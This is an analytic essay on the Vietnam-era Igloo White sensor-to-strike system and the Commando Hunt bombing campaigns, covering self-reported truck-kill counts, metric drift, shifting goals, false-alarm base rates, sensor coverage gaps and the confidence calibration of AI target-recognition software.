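# Automated sensor-to-target loops and the drift of self-reported success metrics

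## Igloo White and the loop from sensor to strike

In a sensor-to-target loop, sensors detect something, people or computers identify it, a weapon strikes it, and a damage report guides the next search and strike. The United States Air Force ran an early one, Igloo White, in southern Laos from December 1967 to the end of 1972. Its purpose was interdiction, which means attacking an enemy's supplies and troops on their way to the battlefield. The main targets were trucks carrying North Vietnamese cargo down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads and paths that supplied the war in South Vietnam. Current military targeting systems follow much the same sequence, and AI agents' reports on their own work are similarly hard to check.

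Seventh Air Force, which directed the bombing, claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, according to *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty, 2005). But on March 30, 1972, near the end of the fourth season, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks, artillery and several divisions of troops. Some crossed the border between the two Vietnams, and others attacked from bases along the trail, where men and supplies had massed despite the bombing. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, asked how the Air Force had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. One of his analysts, C. V. Sturdevant, answered that the sensors had covered only the roads the Air Force knew about.

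The invasion does not strictly contradict the claim. The count may have been too high, and historians still dispute it. It may also have been roughly right without preventing the invasion, if North Vietnam could replace the trucks and needed only part of the cargo to arrive. The count alone cannot show which explanation is correct, and Nalty found that American analysts had few ways to verify the damage beyond lists of explosions.

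### From a fence to a sensor field

Igloo White grew out of a proposal for a fence. By early 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was losing confidence in Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam. That January Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a barrier of barbed wire and mines to slow infiltration and generate targets for aircraft. It would have run 160 miles across Vietnam and Laos, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, objected that it would need too many troops, take too long to build and probably fail, but McNamara still gave the Army money to begin research.

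In the summer of 1966 McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for a defense think tank, to assess the idea. They concluded that Rolling Thunder was having no real effect on the fighting in the South and recommended an "air-supported barrier" in its place. Aircraft would scatter tiny mines along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, together with acoustic sensors adapted from devices for hunting submarines. When a boot or a tire set off a mine, the sensors would transmit the noise to a control center, which would send bombers. The scientists put the cost at perhaps $800 million, not counting aircraft. They also warned that the enemy might trick the sensors, sweep the mines or find new routes. In mid-September, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to comment on the study, McNamara appointed an Army general, Alfred Starbird, to build the system in about a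 year.

The plan's manned half was a line of strongpoints and minefields just south of the border between the two Vietnams. North Vietnamese artillery fire halted its construction early in 1968. The air-supported half began operating over Laos on December 1, 1967. Within weeks commanders diverted it to help defend Khe Sanh, a Marine base under siege, where it won many of its early admirers. The program had several code names, including Practice Nine and Muscle Shoals, before it became Igloo White in June 1968. By July the mines had proved relatively ineffective, according to the since declassified Air Force study *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), and the barrier was turning into a surveillance system.

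Task Force Alpha, an Air Force unit of about 400 people, ran the Infiltration Surveillance Center, the control center at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand. Commando Hunt was a series of seven bombing campaigns against the trail, from the fall of 1968 to the spring of 1972, that used the sensor data along with other intelligence. (Nalty dates the first from October 1968, Caine from November 15.) Commando Bolt was a technique used within those campaigns, starting in November 1969. The center used sensor data to time strikes so that the bombs would meet a moving convoy. The invasion of 1972 ended Commando Hunt, and the center's computer shut down that December.

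Nalty puts the investment at $1.68 billion for surveillance equipment such as sensors and computers, plus $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. In one place he gives the cost of running the system as about $200 million a year, but in another he writes that operations cost at least as much as the initial $2 billion, which implies at least $400 million a year over five years. Other accounts give figures as high as $1 billion a year. Part of the gap may come from how each account separates the cost of operating the sensors from the cost of bombing what they found.

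### One truck through the loop

Igloo White automated the middle of the loop from sensor to strike. Equipment detected vibrations and sounds, relayed and tabulated the signals and, in Commando Bolt, projected where a convoy would be. People decided where to place the sensors, which signals meant trucks and whether to send aircraft. They also dropped the bombs and reported the results.

A committee at Task Force Alpha met daily to choose where to plant strings of sensors to detect trucks, usually three to six in a line along a road. The American ambassador in Laos had to approve each string. An F-4 fighter then flew straight and level at 550 knots and released the sensors one after another while a camera photographed the drop. Staff at the center used the photographs to calculate each sensor's position to within about 40 to 60 meters. Seismic sensors stuck nose-first in the soil and detected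 ground vibrations. Acoustic sensors picked up sound while hanging from trees by their parachutes, or from the ground where there was too little foliage. The cheapest seismic model cost $619 in 1972. Batteries ran down after some weeks, so crews had to keep planting new sensors.

When a convoy passed a string of sensors at night, each sensor it disturbed radioed an identity code. In the early equipment, the code combined one of 31 channels with one of 27 tones, which allowed 837 distinct sensors. An EC-121, a converted four-engine airliner circling at 16,000 to 18,000 feet, relayed the signals to Nakhon Phanom. By 1969, an IBM 360/65 computer there printed a sheet every five minutes showing how often each sensor had gone off in each of the previous 40 minutes. Specialists listened to the audio from acoustic sensors and entered their judgments into the computer, which printed them on the sheet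 as T for truck, A for aircraft or V for voices.

An officer then had to interpret the numbers. Gatlin (1968) described the procedure in *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* after watching the center at work in March 1968. The officer, usually a lieutenant on an eight-hour shift, looked for sensors that had gone off in order along a road. Dividing the distance between two sensors by the time between their first activations gave the column's speed. A longer column keeps a sensor active for longer, so the duration of the signals suggested how many vehicles there were. In one case, the officer calculated that a column was heading north at 17 kilometers an hour and estimated that it had five trucks.

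A convoy's speed also gives its arrival time. At 17 kilometers an hour, it will reach a point three kilometers up the road in about ten and a half minutes, provided it neither stops nor turns off. Speed, number of vehicles and arrival time were all inferred from the pattern of sensor activations, which could mislead because thunderstorms, animals, gunfire, exploding bombs and oversensitive sensors also produced activations.

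The estimate went by radio to an airborne command post, a C-130 transport. Controllers on board decided whether to send a forward air controller, a pilot who looks for targets and directs bombers onto them. Most estimates got no further. Between December 1, 1967, and March 24, 1968, the center sent 3,964 target reports. Forward air controllers confirmed 446 of them, about 11 percent, and aircraft struck 370.

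The other 89 percent were not necessarily false alarms. Gatlin lists why 1,114 reports from January 1968 went unverified in the center's main truck-hunting area. In 374 cases there was no visual contact, which could mean that the road was empty or that trees hid the trucks. Most of the others went unverified for reasons unrelated to the sensors: strikes were already in progress (328), weather covered the target (155) or no forward air controller was available (138). The trail was so busy that pilots on their way to check a report often found a convoy on their own and went after that instead.

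Commando Bolt eliminated the need to search for targets by eye. Task Force Alpha planted longer strings of eight to twelve sensors and put a fighter pilot and an intelligence officer at display screens on a balcony in the control room. When a string activated, Caine explains, the two discussed whether the signals were real, and they could ask an audio specialist to listen in. If they accepted the target, they switched to a map of the road, where the computer moved a mark called the "worm" at the convoy's calculated speed and kept updating its arrival times at preselected strike points. If the worm was due at point Echo at 36 minutes past the hour, the team called for bombs on Echo at that minute.

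The jets found the point by radio navigation and generally dropped cluster bombs, which covered a strip about 3,000 feet long and 1,100 feet to either side of the target. No one had to see a truck at any stage. Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, said at a Pentagon briefing in 1971 that ground sensors could not fix each truck's position, so the Air Force bombed the zone where it knew the trucks were.

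The loop was weakest at reporting strike results back to the person who had called the target. Every assessment officer Gatlin interviewed wanted more feedback from the aircraft on whether the call had been right. Low confirmation rates made officers less willing to declare targets and less sure of the ones they did declare. When feedback did arrive, the officers compared pilots' sightings with their own records and learned what a real convoy looked like on a particular sensor string.

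### From a crew's report to a season's total

Aircrews reported what they had seen after a strike, which was often very little. Caine found that through mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64 percent of the Commando Bolt strikes by fast jets, mainly because of the weather. On the night of January 11, the jets made 23 attacks and reported four fires and one antiaircraft gun silenced. Later photographs indicated 19 destroyed trucks in the area, so the jets may have destroyed more than they reported, but no one could confirm that they had hit the trucks. Two years later, Major General Alton Slay, the operations chief of Seventh Air Force, said he did not think anyone could prove that Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

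Seventh Air Force had rules for converting crew reports into counts of trucks destroyed or damaged, which it totaled for each season. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 6,000 for the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 for the next and 20,000 for 1970–71, which leaves roughly 10,000 of the 46,000 for the last season. The totals cover the whole bombing campaign, including trucks that pilots and gunships (transport planes fitted with side-firing guns) found on their own. By Caine's figures, sensor data from Igloo White played a part in only about a quarter of the trucks destroyed or damaged in the first Commando Hunt campaign.

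A total of this kind is a self-reported metric, a measure of success computed from what a system or its operators record about their own work. Here the crews who dropped the bombs reported what they saw, and the headquarters that directed the campaign added up the reports. The term doesn't imply dishonesty, since a crew can report in good faith a fire that its own bomb started in the brush.

Ground truth is what actually happened, as far as a better and separate source can establish it. For a truck kill, the obvious evidence is a wreck. During the 1969–70 dry season, the Air Force sent two reconnaissance jets at dawn to photograph stretches of road where trucks had reportedly been hit during the night. In the first six weeks, Nalty writes, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The photographs were imperfect evidence because crews sometimes gave the wrong coordinates, and bad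 weather could delay a flight by a day or more while the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. They therefore cannot establish whether the other 96 reported kills were real, and the Air Force left its total unchanged.

Metric drift is a change over time in the relation between a reported number and the thing it is supposed to measure. Suppose two successive seasons each leave 50 wrecks, but crews report 100 kills in the first and 200 in the second. This can happen without anyone lying, if the counting rule loosens or a new weapon's flash looks like a burning truck. The rise from 6,000 trucks to 20,000 in three seasons could reflect heavier traffic, better gunships, drift or a mixture of them, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

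## Stating what success means before counting it

Even an accurate count of destroyed trucks would not have shown whether Igloo White succeeded. The trucks mattered because they carried supplies, and the supplies mattered only if losing them made North Vietnam fight less or negotiate. An auditor of such a system should start by writing down the goal and every step between it and the reported number. On the trail, the steps were these: a sensor activated, an officer identified a truck, an aircraft struck it, the strike destroyed it, the cargo burned, troops in the South ran short, and leaders in Hanoi changed a decision.

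Any of these steps can happen without the next. Mechanics may repair a truck after a strike, and a truck heading back north may be empty. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War* (Thayer, 1975) collects articles from the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which studied the war for the Secretary of Defense. In July 1968, the office's analysts assumed that half of the destroyed trucks had been carrying cargo, at an average of 2.5 tons each. On that assumption, destroying 100 trucks destroyed 125 tons of cargo. Troops in the South would run short only if they had no reserves and North Vietnam failed to send another 125 tons.

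### Activity, output, outcome and goal

Measures of activity count what a system does, such as reporting targets or sending aircraft. Measures of output count what it directly produces, which here meant wrecked trucks and burned cargo. An outcome is the change that output causes for the enemy, and the goal is the reason for wanting that change. The table places the main numbers from Igloo White and Commando Hunt on this scale. A secondary explosion is a blast or fire that follows a strike but doesn't come from the weapon itself. Crews took it as a sign that they had hit fuel or ammunition.

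| Step | Number available | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor activates | Activations on the five-minute printout | Activity |
| An officer identifies a truck | 3,964 target reports, December 1967 to March 1968 | Activity |
| An aircraft strikes | 370 targets struck in the same period | Activity |
| The strike destroys the truck | About 46,000 trucks claimed destroyed or damaged in four dry seasons | Output |
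| The cargo burns | Secondary explosions and fires | Output, by inference |
| Troops in the South run short | Estimated tons leaving Laos for the battlefield | Outcome, in part |
| Hanoi changes a decision | None | Goal |

The tonnage estimate comes closest to measuring an outcome, but a shortage is the gap between what arrives and what the troops need, so measuring it requires a second estimate.

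An output divided by the effort behind it is still an output, not an outcome, and people can disagree about which effort to count. In January 1968 the Systems Analysis office reported that aircraft sent to Igloo White's targets had destroyed or damaged 0.82 trucks per attack sortie (one flight by one aircraft). The figure for all attack sorties in Laos during the first nine months of 1967 was 0.04. Admiral Sharp's headquarters objected that most of the 1967 flights had gone after guns, storage areas and other targets. Counting only the sorties that attacked trucks raised the older figure to about 0.8, which left the sensors with no advantage. The analysts answered that this left out every flight that had looked for trucks and found none, although finding them was the hardest part of the job. The analysts had the stronger argument, since the sensors were there to find trucks, but their 0.04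 did include many flights with other missions.

By April they had also calculated that each truck destroyed or damaged by sorties using the sensors cost about $13,000, compared with about $56,000 for American armed reconnaissance flights over Laos in 1967. The $13,000 covered only the attack sorties, not the sensors, the relay aircraft or the control center.

### How the aim moved

The July 1968 article set two objectives for the bombing of North Vietnam and Laos. One was to hold the flow of men and supplies below what the enemy needed to expand his forces or step up the fighting in the South. The other was to make the war hard enough on Hanoi that it would want to negotiate. The article also defined interdiction as a failure if the enemy could maintain or increase his forces regardless of the level of bombing. Enemy attacks had risen fivefold since 1965, so by that test interdiction had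 failed.

McNamara wanted the barrier as an alternative to bombing the North, but its builders and operators described its purpose differently. General Starbird's planning group promised "large-scale, selective interdiction" that would weaken the enemy as a fighting force. Seventh Air Force's August 1967 plan called the system an addition to the existing effort and warned against treating it as a final solution. General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force, told his staff in March 1968 that the sensors were another set of eyes.

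McNamara also set a numerical goal, a threefold increase in damage to enemy resources, and Gatlin reports that the system surpassed it. Aircraft destroyed 8.7 times as many trucks in December 1967 as in December 1966, or 3.8 times as many after Seventh Air Force's analysts adjusted for heavier traffic. The same analysts attributed part of the increase to night-vision scopes, additional forward air controllers, a C-130 used as a strike aircraft, and the larger number of trucks the enemy was sending. Commanders can therefore meet such a goal because more supplies are on the road, even though interdiction is meant to reduce that flow.

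In the spring of 1968, as the mines failed and the barrier became a surveillance system, the control center planned to stop reporting individual convoys as targets and to look for larger concentrations of trucks. The Systems Analysis office agreed that Igloo White was mainly an intelligence system, but could not say whether the general picture it gave of enemy traffic was worth about $300 million a year.

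Truck kills then became the most prominent claim of the Commando Hunt campaigns, although only 17 percent of the strike sorties in the 1970–71 season attacked trucks. More than twice as many attacked roads and other transport routes. As American troops left Vietnam, the campaigns gained another aim, which Nalty describes as preventing an offensive that would exploit the withdrawal. Air Force studies also argued that the bombing helped impose a "ceiling" on enemy activity.

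It was hard to settle whether a ceiling existed. A study by several government departments, sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense after the 1969–70 season, concluded that it did not. By its figures, enough supplies had reached South Vietnam to support more fighting than the enemy chose to start, and 85 percent of his supplies came from sources that the bombing did not affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the study did not explain why North Vietnam kept expanding its road network if it had spare capacity, or why it left its troops short of food and medicine. Both sides had a point, and a quiet year in the South was consistent with either view. After the 1970–71 season, the Joint Chiefs made a forecast that was easier to test than a general claim about a ceiling. They judged that North Vietnam could mount limited offensives but could not sustain them in Cambodia and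 northern South Vietnam at the same time.

### When a new goal protects an old claim

Changing a goal is often sensible. Dropping the mines was reasonable because they did not work, and official reports recorded the failure. A legitimate revision has a reason that would hold even if the old results had been good. It also keeps those results on the record and defines what would count as failure from then on. When people change the measure after a disappointing result and go on claiming success, the revision protects their claim.

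Gatlin credits the system with surpassing McNamara's damage goal, then warns in the next paragraph against judging it by truck kills, since its direct contribution to them looked small. The warning was sound, because a forward air controller often spotted the same trucks as the sensors and nobody could tell which had led to the kill. But the same problem weakens the favorable result, which also relied on truck kills.

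In October 1970, B-52s and fighters began bombing four areas where roads from North Vietnam entered Laos. Supplies kept getting through, and once dry-season traffic was fully under way, they came in at nearly the previous year's rate. Seventh Air Force's commander defended the bombing as a delaying action and asked that his headquarters' judgment count as evidence. Delay is a reasonable military aim, and the enemy's main push did start three weeks later than the year before, but unusually bad weather could explain some or all of that. Analysts for the Secretary of Defense found no significant reduction in the supplies entering Laos, and a study at Seventh Air Force itself recommended against repeating the effort.

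### Supplies in and supplies out

Seventh Air Force's main attempt to measure an outcome was a pair of estimates, input and throughput. Input was the tonnage that entered Laos from North Vietnam, and throughput was the tonnage that left Laos for South Vietnam or Cambodia. From November 1969 through June 1970, it estimated just under 64,000 tons of input and nearly 21,000 tons of throughput, or about a third of input. From October 1970 through April 1971, it estimated 60,518 tons of input and 7,070 tons of throughput, or about 12 percent, so by these estimates the campaign had become much more effective.

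Analysts estimated throughput by counting the trucks that sensors detected near the exits from Laos, subtracting those that aircrews reported destroying between the sensors and the border, and adding a small allowance for boats. Suppose the sensors detected 100 trucks and crews claimed to have destroyed 40. The estimate would be 60 truckloads, but if the crews had destroyed only 10, then 90 got through. An inflated kill count therefore lowered the throughput estimate and made the outcome look better, so the estimate could not serve as independent evidence for the kills.

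The estimate also depended on the sensors that helped to find the targets. Analysts relied on them because only the sensors monitored the roads consistently and in all weather. But a truck on a road without sensors was less likely to be bombed and was not counted in the throughput. If drivers moved to such roads, measured throughput would fall and the bombing would seem to be working. In February 1971 the American command in Saigon noted that sensors had detected 11 vehicles on Route 110A, the road used to measure truck traffic into Cambodia. It thought the enemy was probably moving much of the cargo down a river instead.

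Seventh Air Force knew that the sensors missed traffic, and said so when it helped its case. In May 1970 its parent command, Pacific Air Forces, pointed out that the sensors had counted at most 2,100 more trucks entering Laos than returning, while crews claimed to have destroyed or damaged almost 10,000. Seventh Air Force answered that the sensors covered too few roads to make the comparison valid. If that was true, its estimates of input and throughput were doubtful for the same reason.

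Low throughput also did not mean that the missing cargo had been destroyed. Pacific Air Forces found that about 5,000 more tons had entered the Chavane area, 25 miles from the South Vietnamese border, than had left it. Some of this may have been destroyed or used, but the rest could have been stored for the next season. The 5,000 tons was large compared with the reported throughput of 7,070 tons.

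### How much the enemy needed

The July 1968 article that Thayer reprinted compared the supplies destroyed by bombing with the supplies the enemy needed. In 1967 Communist forces in and around South Vietnam received about 67 tons a day from the North, 50 across the border between the two Vietnams and 17 through Laos. This was roughly a twentieth of the 1,200 or so tons that North Vietnam and its forces in Laos consumed each day. Bombing destroyed about 33 tons a day, but only about 6 were bound for the South. North Vietnam could replace those 6 tons, less than three truckloads, by using slightly less at home.

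If troops need few supplies, even a large count of destroyed trucks is weak evidence of success. If they need *N* tons a day and bombing destroys a fraction *p* of the cargo on the way, the North has to send *N*/(1 − *p*) tons. To deliver 17 tons, it has to send 34 if half is lost and 170 if nine-tenths is lost. In the second case, the bombers destroy 153 tons a day, which at 2.5 tons a truck is about 61 loaded trucks a day, or nearly 13,000 in a seven-month dry season, and the troops still receive everything they need.

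The analysts thought the roads could carry such an increase, since the tightest stretch in North Vietnam had room for another 319 tons a day. They also expected the Soviet Union, which built about 450,000 trucks a year, to replace the losses. But their road figures did not account for the effects of bombing. The Joint Staff also complained that an earlier article on truck losses had left out repairs, travel time and cargo transfers.

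North Vietnam's need also grew in 1970, when it lost its supply bases in Cambodia and came to depend far more on the trail, so the 17-ton figure cannot be applied to later seasons. Even so, after the 1970–71 campaign the Joint Chiefs estimated that North Vietnam had delivered or stockpiled for delivery about a quarter of what it sent into Laos that year. They concluded that this was enough to maintain its forces almost indefinitely.

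The Joint Staff had made the more basic objection in 1968, when it told the Systems Analysis office that the military objective was to make supporting the war as difficult and costly as possible and to get North Vietnam to stop directing it, not to destroy truck traffic. This was a fair criticism of an article that had judged the campaign by the share of trucks destroyed. But "as difficult and costly as possible" has no threshold for failure, and the Joint Staff went on to cite 10,466 destroyed trucks in the campaign's favor.

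Before any count begins, an auditor should have written answers to these questions:

- What is the system supposed to change, by when, and what would show that it had failed?
- Which step toward the goal does the reported number measure, and what evidence connects that step to the next one?
- If the number is a rate, does the divisor include the attempts that found nothing?
- How much does the enemy need, and how quickly can he replace what he loses?
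- Do the sensors or crews that produce the claim also supply the evidence for checking it?
- Could the number rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the system, such as heavier traffic or a looser counting rule?
- Who may change the goal, and where will the results under the old one remain on record?

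## Checking what the sensors detect and miss

A sensor can signal a truck when none is there, or miss one that passes. These errors need separate checks because a false alarm produces a report that someone can follow up, while a missed truck produces no report. The system's own records therefore cannot show how many trucks it missed.

### False alarms on the trail

Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that detecting trucks and people with the seismic sensors was easier than distinguishing them from wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs. During the siege of Khe Sanh, American bombs and shells set off the sensors so often that the officers at Nakhon Phanom could not log every activation. Caine writes that the staff later found ways to screen out only some of these activations.

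One way to reduce false alarms was to make the sensors less sensitive. In the summer of 1969 the Air Force experimented with the gain of its seismic sensors, or how much they amplify vibrations, to find the most sensitive setting that was still reliable. A lower gain means fewer alarms from frogs, but the sensor may miss a distant truck. Most detectors have a similar setting, and changing it reduces one type of error but increases the other.

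Officers used the order in which sensors went off to calculate a convoy's speed and to help recognize false alarms. A truck moving at 17 kilometers an hour covers about 280 meters a minute, so it sets off a string of sensors spaced 300 meters apart one after another, at intervals of roughly a minute. A thunderclap sets them all off in the same minute, and an animal near one sensor may set off only that one.

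Caine describes this filtering as a matter of judgment. The officers weighed the number, strength and duration of the activations and their movement from sensor to sensor, and they knew how individual sensors tended to behave. But any filter discards some real trucks. Suppose three sensors in a string still work, each detects 90 percent of passing trucks, and their misses are unrelated. An officer who waits for all three to go off will catch only 73 percent of the trucks. If five sensors work and he waits for any three, he will catch 99 percent. Aircraft dropped strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the fall. The filter works less well on false alarms that share a cause, such as a storm, which can trip a whole string.

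### Why rare targets make most alarms false

Even a good sensor can produce mostly false alarms if trucks rarely pass it. In an invented example, an officer watches one stretch of road for 1,000 short intervals, and trucks pass in 20 of them. The sensor signals in 90 percent of the intervals with trucks. It also signals in 5 percent of the intervals without trucks, which is its false alarm rate.

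| | Truck passes | No truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No signal | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 signals, about 27 percent, come from trucks. Most are false because the false alarm rate, though low, applies to 980 empty intervals, while the detection rate applies to only 20 intervals with trucks. In general, if *p* is the share of intervals with trucks (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of signals that are real, which engineers call precision, is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

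Precision therefore depends on traffic as well as on the sensor. If trucks pass in 200 of the 1,000 intervals, the same sensor gives 180 real signals and 40 false ones, and its precision rises to 82 percent. According to Caine, about 275 trucks were on the roads of Laos at any given time at night during the first Commando Hunt campaign. A signal from a busy road on such a night was more likely to come from a truck than the same signal from a quiet road in the rainy season. An auditor who sees precision improve should check whether traffic has risen before crediting the equipment.

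Overall accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, can also mislead. The sensor in the table is right in 949 of 1,000 intervals, or about 95 percent. A broken sensor that never signals would be right in 980 of them, or 98 percent.

Filling in the table requires knowing when trucks really passed. Seventh Air Force had some of this information from its forward air controllers. In November 1969 its analysts compared the number of trucks officers at the center had estimated with the number pilots had seen. The figures were very close, although the officers tended to overestimate large convoys slightly. This is good evidence that the officers could count the trucks in a convoy. But the comparison covers only convoys that both the officers and the pilots found, so it cannot measure how often the officers reported convoys that did not exist or how often trucks passed without a report.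 The center had reported only significant groups of trucks since the end of March 1968, so the result may not hold for trucks traveling alone.

### Roads without sensors

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the sensors can detect. A detection rate applies only to this share. If sensors detect 90 percent of the trucks that pass them, but half of all trucks use other roads, the system detects 45 percent of all trucks.

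Nobody knew how much of the trail the sensors covered, because the Air Force could plant them only along routes it had already found. Nalty writes that every dry season revealed unsuspected parts of the network, which may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and trails and 1,000 miles of pipeline. Even at the height of the bombing, North Vietnam was building one or two miles of new road a day.

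The equipment also limited how much of the network could be monitored. The improved sensors due in the field in mid-1970 had enough radio codes for 20,480 devices, but the computer could handle only slightly more than 2,000. Placed in strings of five, that many sensors would make about 400 strings, or one for every 30 miles of a 12,000-mile network. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, since one string can monitor a long road if it has no turnoffs, but the North Vietnamese kept building bypasses.

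The sensors were also there mainly to find trucks, but people and cargo moved along footpaths, bicycle paths and rivers as well, and fuel moved through the pipelines. Coverage varied with the time of day too. On the later acoustic sensors, the center could turn off the microphone to save the battery. At first the staff hardly did this, for fear of missing something. Once they had learned the enemy's usual hours, they listened mostly during those hours and only sampled the rest of the day. This was a sensible way to save batteries, but the staff would take longer to notice a change in the enemy's schedule.

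A road covered by sensors could also appear empty when it was not. In the early system, 40 to 60 percent of the sensor data was lost on its way to the center because of radio interference, faults on the relay aircraft and overloaded equipment. By early 1969 the loss was down to about 17 percent. Several times in 1968 the number of signals dropped sharply, as if traffic had stopped. The staff eventually traced the drops to American EB-66 aircraft jamming enemy electronics to support B-52 strikes. Sensors also went silent because of their batteries, and most of the "long life" sensors that aircraft dropped in North Vietnam in October 1968 lasted less than a month. To treat silence as evidence of an empty road, an auditor needs a regular test signal from each sensor and a record of when the link was working.

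### How the buildup of 1972 went unmeasured

On May 20, 1972, seven weeks after North Vietnam invaded the South, Sturdevant gave General Clay his explanation of how the Air Force had missed so much equipment. He wrote that the estimates of enemy supplies had been wrong and that everyone now recognized it. He attributed the error to the assumption that the sensors covered the road network adequately, not to the sensors themselves.

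Sturdevant suggested that much of the equipment may have traveled at least part of the way on roads the Air Force did not know about. During the last campaign, intelligence specialists had traced one such road, Route 29, and found some smaller ones, but they had almost certainly missed many others. River traffic remained hard to monitor, and nobody had worked out the pattern of bicycle paths and foot trails.

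Sturdevant thought that sensors could have detected such a buildup only if air and ground reconnaissance had found most of the routes, aircraft had planted far more sensors, and the center had enough people and equipment to handle the extra signals. He concluded that in southern Laos the loss of life and the expense would have been prohibitive.

His explanation is plausible but was partly a guess. He could point to a few newly discovered roads, and he inferred the rest from the size of the invasion. Inflated counts of truck kills lowered the throughput estimate, which could have produced the same error even with a sensor on every road. Both problems may have contributed.

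Colonel Sheridan Moran of Air Force intelligence defended the sensors before Congress, saying they had detected unusual traffic in southern Laos and just north of the border between the two Vietnams. American commanders had expected an offensive of some kind, and in January they had asked to plant sensors in the demilitarized zone along that border. But Moran conceded that the size and frequency of convoys had not shown that North Vietnam would mount a full-scale invasion instead of infiltrating troops for sudden attacks on towns and bases, as it had before.

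Moran's defense and Sturdevant's explanation are compatible. Sensors on the known roads can show that traffic is heavier than usual and still miss a large part of it. In that case, they are useful as a warning but unreliable for measuring how much the enemy has moved.

### Detections that led to no attack

Most of the truck movements the center did detect were never reported to a pilot. The Air Force estimated that during Commando Hunt III, the dry-season campaign of 1969–70, Task Force Alpha sent the airborne command post only about 4 percent of the truck sequences it processed. A sequence was a series of sensor activations that looked like trucks moving along a road. The command post passed about one-eighth of these reports to a forward air controller or a strike aircraft, so about 5 of every 1,000 sequences got that far.

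The center sent only the most promising reports, mainly because the command post could not handle one for every movement. Strikes based on these reports accounted for less than 1 percent of the trucks that crews reported destroyed or damaged in southern Laos. These figures exclude Commando Bolt, in which the center called for strikes directly.

This differs greatly from the first campaign, in which Caine credits sensor data with a part in about a quarter of truck kills. The two figures use different tests, though, and it is easier for sensor data to play a part in a kill than to be the reason for the attack. Task Force Alpha also directed many of the strikes itself in the first campaign, but the airborne command post took over that job in April 1969.

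On October 1, 1970, the center began sending traffic reports straight to aircraft. Crews were skeptical at first. By March and April 1971, the center was passing on about 30 percent of its sequences to aircraft or the command post, up from 4 percent earlier. Crews attributed 2,283 destroyed or damaged trucks to these reports in those two months, about a fifth of all those reported in southern Laos. But the Air Force had no way of knowing how many of the trucks the crews would have found on their own, so it couldn't tell how much credit the sensors deserved.

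The remaining sequences went no further because no aircraft were nearby or those nearby were busy. Some of these gaps were predictable. Daytime flights often returned late in the afternoon, when the ground crews changed shifts, before the night patrols arrived. During the last campaign, North Vietnam ran convoys in those few hours with comparatively little risk. Better sensors would not have helped, since too few aircraft were available.

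An auditor should therefore record how many detections survive each step and why the others drop out. Otherwise a low number of kills could look like a failure of the sensors even when they had detected the trucks. The selection also affects any test of accuracy, because if the center passes on only its most convincing sequences, pilots will confirm a larger share of them than they would of the sensors' output as a whole.

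### Accuracy and confidence in targeting software

Target-recognition software makes the same two kinds of error, and it also attaches a confidence score to each detection. An operator may read a score of 90 percent as a nine-in-ten chance that the detection is right. The score is calibrated if about 90 of every 100 detections with that score are right.

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that badly overestimated its own accuracy. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25 percent, but its confidence was about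 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data and said the overconfidence worried him more than the low accuracy.

The report does not give the number of images in the test or explain how the Air Force measured accuracy. It also concerns an experimental program from five years ago, so the 25 percent figure can't be applied to the software now in use. The report still illustrates why accuracy and calibration need separate tests. If software is right a quarter of the time and gives confidence scores of about 25 percent, an analyst can treat its detections as tips to look into. If the same software gives scores of 90 percent, the analyst would expect 10 mistakes in 100 detections when there would actually be 75.

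To check calibration, an auditor groups detections by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its detections that were real. The result holds only for conditions like those of the test. A classifier learns which features of its training images go with each label. A missile seen from above may lack the features that identified it from the side, and a fuel truck may have them. The software computes its score from the features it finds and doesn't lower it for an unfamiliar view unless the designers add a separate check. More varied training data can help, but Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are hard to get. Developers therefore make artificial images from real ones, and they have to test these against real images too.

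Calibration can also fail when the images look exactly as they did in training but targets are rarer. If the earlier sensor, with 90 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, is tested on 500 images with trucks and 500 without, it gives 450 real signals and 25 false ones, so about 95 percent are real. On the road where trucks pass in 20 of 1,000 intervals, only 27 percent of its signals are real. A confidence score set from the first test would be far too high on that road, although the detector works just as well there. A test report should therefore give the share of test images that contained targets.

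### The published figures for Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the program, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

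These accounts may describe different trials, since Trajectory Magazine places the first deployment in the Middle East. They could also both be true of the same software, because a detector with many false alarms can still find things that people miss. The sensor in the table above is right about 95 percent of the time, yet 73 percent of its alarms are false. Kraus also recounts a raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

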